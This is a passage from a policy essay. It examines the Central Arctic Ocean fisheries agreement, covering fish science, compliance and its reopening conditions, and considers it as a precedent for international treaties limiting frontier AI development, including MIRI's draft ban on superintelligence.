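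Balton attributes this to governments putting their differences aside to pursue common interests. The parties also had an easier task than the Arctic Council. Russia did not chair their conference, and their subject was single and rather technical, with no industry for any of them to protect. A government that stayed away could also have lost its say over a future fishery, since it would not have been there to object.

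Norway and Russia also kept setting joint quotas for the Barents Sea after the invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that governments were more willing to keep talking about fisheries than about most other subjects. The Central Arctic Ocean agreement gave all ten parties a reason and a place to meet, but it is less clear how much cooperation the meetings have produced. Bouffard counts the parties' attendance and their decisions by consensus as successes, but the parties have repeatedly postponed the decision they disagree on most.

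### What scientists know about the fish

The most detailed published results come from MOSAiC, an international expedition that drifted across the Arctic in 2019 and 2020 aboard a German icebreaker frozen into the pack ice. Pauline Snoeijs-Leijonmalm and colleagues reported on its search for fish in the journal *Science Advances* in 2022. They used sonar to trace a continuous layer of zooplankton and small fish, at depths of 100 to 500 metres, for 3,170 kilometres across the Eurasian Basin, the European and Russian side of the deep Arctic Ocean. They also found lanternfish, squid, ice cod and small numbers of Atlantic cod, which had come from Norwegian spawning grounds and had lived in Arctic waters for up to six years.

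That last result shows that cod, a commercially valuable species, can reach the central Arctic and survive there for years. It doesn't show that cod breed there or are numerous enough to support a fishery. Nor can sonar along one ship's route be used to estimate the stock for the whole Agreement Area, much of which lies on the other side of the ocean.

China made this point more broadly in March 2025, when it told the scientific group that no one had systematically or quantitatively surveyed fish populations in the central Arctic. China's own expeditions had worked around the Chukchi shelf and plateau, on the Pacific side. It proposed that the parties choose priority areas and survey them together with agreed methods.

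In July 2026 Bouffard told the UN workshop that the high seas of the central Arctic had very few fish and that long periods of ice cover kept productivity low. Bouffard expected any increase to come mainly from fish migrating north. This is a summary by the conference chair and includes no survey figures, but it is consistent with the MOSAiC results.

The day before the Brussels conference opened, the parties' anniversary symposium included a session on new discoveries in the Arctic Ocean. Müller (2026), in *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement*, describes speaking there about how sea ice supports marine life. That topic is more relevant to the dispute over vulnerable ecosystems than to the size of any fish stock. More work on fish may come from ICES, the scientific council that the Asian parties had not wanted to lead the treaty's research. Its working group on the central Arctic has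 chosen commercial species and exploratory fishing as two of its next five topics.

The parties are therefore far from meeting the reopening condition. They have some evidence on where fish live and how cod might arrive, but very little on how many fish there are.

### Has the agreement restrained anyone?

As far as anyone has reported, the parties have complied fully with the restriction on commercial fishing, and Balton wrote in June 2026 that there had still been no such fishing. But boats also stayed away before the Oslo Declaration, when no special rule kept them out and part of the area was already free of ice in summer. The simplest explanation, which fits the forecast in the treaty's preamble, is that the area has hardly any fish worth the cost of the trip, and boats would very probably have stayed away without the treaty.

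The treaty is more likely to have had an effect on exploratory fishing. A government might pay for a voyage that no company would find profitable, but the treaty rules out such voyages for now. Russia has argued that exploratory fishing is valuable. If a Russian ministry had a ship and a plan ready and was holding them back because of the treaty, that would be real restraint. But CAOFA's record of the 2025 meetings contains no such case. The scientific group set aside time to review exploratory fishing plans in case a party proposed one.

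The agreement's effect on research is also hard to see so far. MOSAiC finished before the treaty entered into force, and China's expeditions belong to its national programme. The clearest sign of an effect would be surveys that the parties would not have carried out separately, such as one in which ships from several countries used the same methods and pooled their results.

To show that the agreement restrains commercial fishing, researchers would first have to find a stock that fleets could profitably catch. They could then use satellite tracking to see whether boats fished up to the edge of the Agreement Area and stopped there. This test would work poorly off Alaska, where the United States has closed its own waters, so boats would have to stop much further south. It would be more informative on the European side, if cod or another commercial species became common there. Researchers would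 also have to allow for ice and distance, which might keep boats out even without the agreement.

If boats from non-parties began fishing in the area while similar boats from the ten parties stayed out, the treaty would be a plausible reason for the difference. Internal records could provide more direct evidence. They might show that a government cited the agreement when it refused a company's application to fish, or that a shipowner cancelled an order for an ice-capable trawler because of the closure. Such records could reveal an effect before any boat reached the area, whereas the tracking data would be useful only once there were fish worth catching.

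## The agreement as a model for limits on AI capabilities

Several authors already recommend the agreement as a model, mainly for governing other industries in the same ocean, although nobody can yet show that it has stopped a fleet from fishing there. *The Central Arctic Ocean as a beacon of hope for the global ocean* (Huntington, Fong and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to take the same approach to shipping, seabed mining and other industry in the area. More than 1,000 scientists have signed a letter asking for this, at least until researchers understand the ecosystem better. Balton suggests that the agreement could also guide efforts to restore cooperation in the Arctic.

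Huntington and colleagues caution that some governments may have expected that fishing would not start soon, and so gave up little by signing while gaining a say in decisions. If so, the agreement is good evidence that governments will accept a limit when they give up little, but weak evidence that they would accept a limit on AI that required them to give up a lot.

### What AI authors cite instead

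People who write about AI treaties mostly look to arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that draw on nuclear bodies, civil aviation, climate science and the CERN physics laboratory. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how treaties end, and includes the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties alongside arms control. Neither of the last two studies includes the Arctic agreement among its cases.

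In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, published a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), includes notes on the precedents for each article. The notes for Article I cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as an example of governments preventing a dangerous new technology. The Arctic agreement would have fitted well there. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft lists its main precedents, nearly all of them arms treaties, but does not include the Arctic agreement. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the draft, also mentions the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

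Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collects cases of technological restraint and has described a longlist of about 160 candidates. *Paths Untaken* (2022), the Verfassungsblog essay that introduces the project, mentions radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and many others. It does not mention the Arctic agreement, which is understandable because the essay is about technologies and the agreement is about fishing, which does not depend on a new one.

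No published work on AI appears to discuss the agreement in detail, so the argument below is a reconstruction of what an advocate could say, along with the likely objections.

### Why an early ban is cheap

Before an activity is profitable, companies have no profits from it to defend and governments have no industry to protect. Governments also don't know which of them would do best in a race, so each has to compare a ban with how well it could expect to do in a race, on average. If the ban is conditional, it only delays a government that hopes to profit later.

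Suppose, for illustration, that ten parties would each gain 100 from a well-managed fishery. If they race to fish instead, overfishing ruins the stock, and the leader gains 150 while the other nine gain 20 each. If all ten are equally likely to lead, each would gain an average of (150 + 9 × 20) ÷ 10 = 33 from racing, so they all prefer a ban that leads to a managed fishery.

Now suppose one party knows it would lead. It would get 150 from racing and only 100 from the managed fishery, so it would lose 50 by joining. The other nine would still gain 80 each from the ban. They could cover the leader's loss by paying less than 6 each, provided they could agree on the payment and the leader trusted them to make it.

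A party will prefer the race if it puts its chance of leading, p, above about 62%, because 150p + 20(1 − p) then exceeds 100. If two rivals each think they have a 65% chance, both will want to race, although at least one must be overconfident.

The example also assumes that the ban ends in a managed fishery. The 2018 agreement does not guarantee this, because any one party can end the agreement in 2037. If a managed fishery and a delayed race were equally likely, the ban would be worth 66.5 to each party, still about twice as much as racing immediately. The real governments were also in unequal positions, since the coastal states could catch some of the fish in their own waters, but none of the governments had a fleet fishing in the area.

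### Profits and a likely leader

AI companies are in a very different position. Maas lists features that seem to have helped people abandon technologies in the past, including a long path to an uncertain payoff with no profitable uses along the way. AI mostly lacks these features. A company that hopes to build superintelligence can sell the models it makes on the way there.

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took about four and five times that many, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but companies would have to stop training new ones above a limit they had already passed. This is more like asking fleets to leave the Donut Hole in 1988, when catches were excellent, than like closing the central Arctic before commercial fishing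 began there.

The leader in AI is also easier to identify. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In the example with invented numbers, the United States could be the party that loses 50 by joining, though a seven-month lead is short enough to leave some doubt.

Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that the leader could lose too, because an AI race, unlike a fishing race, might kill everyone. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Suppose that racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a ban carries none. The leader's prize of 150 is then worth only 135 on average, before counting the catastrophe itself. The leader should prefer the ban if it would count the catastrophe as a loss of more than 350, which is three and a half times what the ban is worth to it. A government would presumably value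 its country's survival at far more than that.

The reply is persuasive only to governments that believe the risk is substantial. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The Arctic governments could sign without settling how likely a stock collapse was, because they gave up so little by waiting.

A legal argument depends less on what governments believe. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even without scientific agreement on how large it is. They could cite the Arctic agreement as an example of governments acting on precaution, and Balton thinks it may be the best one in international law. However, the ten parties chose to be bound, and they were applying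 a rule that most of them had already accepted for fisheries. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that other states have a duty to restrict AI.

### Who has to agree

Limiting AI is easier than limiting fishing in one respect, because the draft treaty would start with only two governments, the United States and China, and add others later, while the Arctic agreement needed ten. But private companies do most of the work that the treaty would restrict, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that work.

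Outsiders to an AI agreement would also be far more dangerous than outsiders to the Arctic one. If a Panamanian trawler fished the Agreement Area, the parties would lose some fish and could then try to keep the next boat out. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their draft therefore lets parties respond to a project to build one with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks, whereas the Arctic agreement has no penalties.

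Fishing boats in the central Arctic would depend on a few nearby ports, and AI developers similarly depend on a few companies. As MIRI points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments that control these companies could refuse chips to a country outside the treaty, much as the Arctic parties could refuse port services to an outside fleet.

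### Drawing the line

The Arctic parties restricted an activity that was easy to describe, commercial fishing in a particular area of water. The boundary of that area can move, but a captain can still find it on a chart, whereas an AI capability has no such boundary. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define the forbidden system as whatever could lead to human extinction. Regulators have to act before the harm occurs, so they need clear thresholds for the steps that come before it.

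The history of weapons law supports drawing such lines early. The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* compares three sets of rules under the UN convention on conventional weapons. Governments drew a clear line for blinding lasers early, and the law shaped the weapons' later development. They had much more trouble regulating landmines, which were already in their arsenals, and they left loopholes in the definition of incendiary weapons.

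Regulators can set a numerical limit on training compute, but the same amount of compute produces more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A fixed limit would gradually lose most of its effect. The draft therefore includes a technical body that can lower the thresholds, and restrictions on research into better algorithms. That could work, although each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under control.

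Enforcing the line is also harder, because a training run takes place inside a building, while a fishing boat is in open water and has to land its catch somewhere. Scher and colleagues reply that the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips. Their draft would move any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. For research on algorithms they rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, which seems much less secure. Wasil and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. It has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The Arctic agreement is little help here, because its parties have not yet had any fishing to inspect.

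### Research that creates the danger

A survey ship can count cod without creating a fishery. Governments can disagree about where research ends, as they did over exploratory fishing, but even a voyage with a doubtful scientific purpose leaves only data and a somewhat smaller stock. In AI, by contrast, the most direct way to learn whether a more capable model is safe is to train it, and by then the model exists. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before that point, because once such a model exists, regulators would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones.

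The ten parties to the Arctic agreement gave up fishing and promised more research, but the parties to an AI treaty would have to give up some of the research they could use to decide when to lift the restrictions.

Researchers could still do a lot without training stronger systems. They can study how existing models work internally and develop methods for proving that a system meets a safety requirement, which Finke discusses as a possible basis for relaxing limits. But it is hard to know whether the results would apply to stronger systems. Scher and colleagues themselves expect much harder problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability. If they are right, years of success with permitted models would not fully settle whether stronger ones can be made safe. Fisheries scientists don't have this problem, because they survey the same stock that boats would later catch.

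### A decade of talks

The agreement was signed ten years after the American resolution of 2008 and entered into force almost three years later. The parties had this much time because the ice retreated slowly and few fish arrived. AI developers can change the situation within months. Finke cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build, and recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The Arctic agreement requires six months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve, and during that time the other parties could try to ensure that the departing state did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

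Governments could save time by preparing a text before they are ready to sign it, which is one purpose of the MIRI draft. They could also proceed in stages, as Scher and colleagues suggest, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding binding limits later. The Arctic negotiators similarly settled for a non-binding declaration among five states in 2015 and then negotiated a treaty among ten parties. This part of the precedent applies fairly well to AI, though negotiators would have to go through the stages much faster.

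### What is still out of reach

The case for acting early applies only to capabilities that nobody has yet. As of December 2026, this excludes a lot, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. Two important capabilities remain: superintelligence, and AI that can do all of AI research without people.

Automated AI research may not be far off. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median predictions for it range from 2028 to 2033. Governments that wanted to set a limit before anyone reached this capability would have to move much faster than they did in the Arctic.

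Limits on AI capabilities would also pose a dilemma that the Arctic parties avoided. Capabilities that nobody has yet are hard to define in law, while the steps that regulators can measure, such as large training runs, are already part of a profitable business. In the central Arctic, sending a boat across the line to fish was easy to define, and no company was doing it.

The best option may be to restrict a specific step that companies have not yet taken, such as letting AI systems design and train their successors without human approval. Companies would lose less from this than from a cap on training, though they would still give up an advantage they can foresee. Regulators would have to decide how much human involvement counts as approval and check inside the companies that it takes place.

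### When to lift the limit

How a restriction should end depends partly on its purpose. Herzog and Parson's *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (2016) studies twelve moratoria, on subjects from whaling to human cloning, and distinguishes three types. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to assess and control a danger. A principled-conflict moratorium expresses a position in a dispute over values. A bargaining moratorium helps the parties reach a deal that benefits them all.

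On these definitions, the Arctic agreement is mainly a risk-management moratorium, because the parties are waiting for evidence about the fish. It is also partly a bargaining moratorium, since it postpones deciding how to divide the catch. The MIRI draft is also a risk-management moratorium. A permanent ban on superintelligence would fall under principled conflicts if its supporters objected to the technology no matter how safe it became.

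Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions: researchers have solved problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. These conditions are more demanding than the reopening condition in the Arctic agreement, which lists factors for the parties to consider but sets no standard of proof. Both leave the final judgement to governments and let a single member of the deciding group keep the restrictions in place. The Arctic group has ten members, and the MIRI council would start with two. The largest difference is that, if members disagree, one objection can end the Arctic agreement in 2037, while the MIRI draft would continue, with a review every three years.

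Finke found no specific criteria for ending the whole agreement in any of the treaties surveyed. Finke recommends a fixed period, with the parties setting up a new organisation at its start. When the period ends, that organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. This resembles the Arctic agreement, which has a fixed term and a research programme, but the Arctic parties put off creating an organisation. Finke also warns that companies may spend a fixed term preparing to race as soon as the limit expires. Fishing companies could likewise order ice-capable trawlers before 2037.

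Finke also considers letting a council of experts decide when to relax the limits. Governments might be less willing to join, because the council could weigh the risks differently from them. The Arctic parties take advice from scientists but keep the decision for themselves. Finke points out that, whoever decides, a condition that everyone can check is often a poor guide to the actual risk. The Arctic parties avoided this problem by setting no test, so the scientists' findings can never oblige a reluctant government to let fishing begin.
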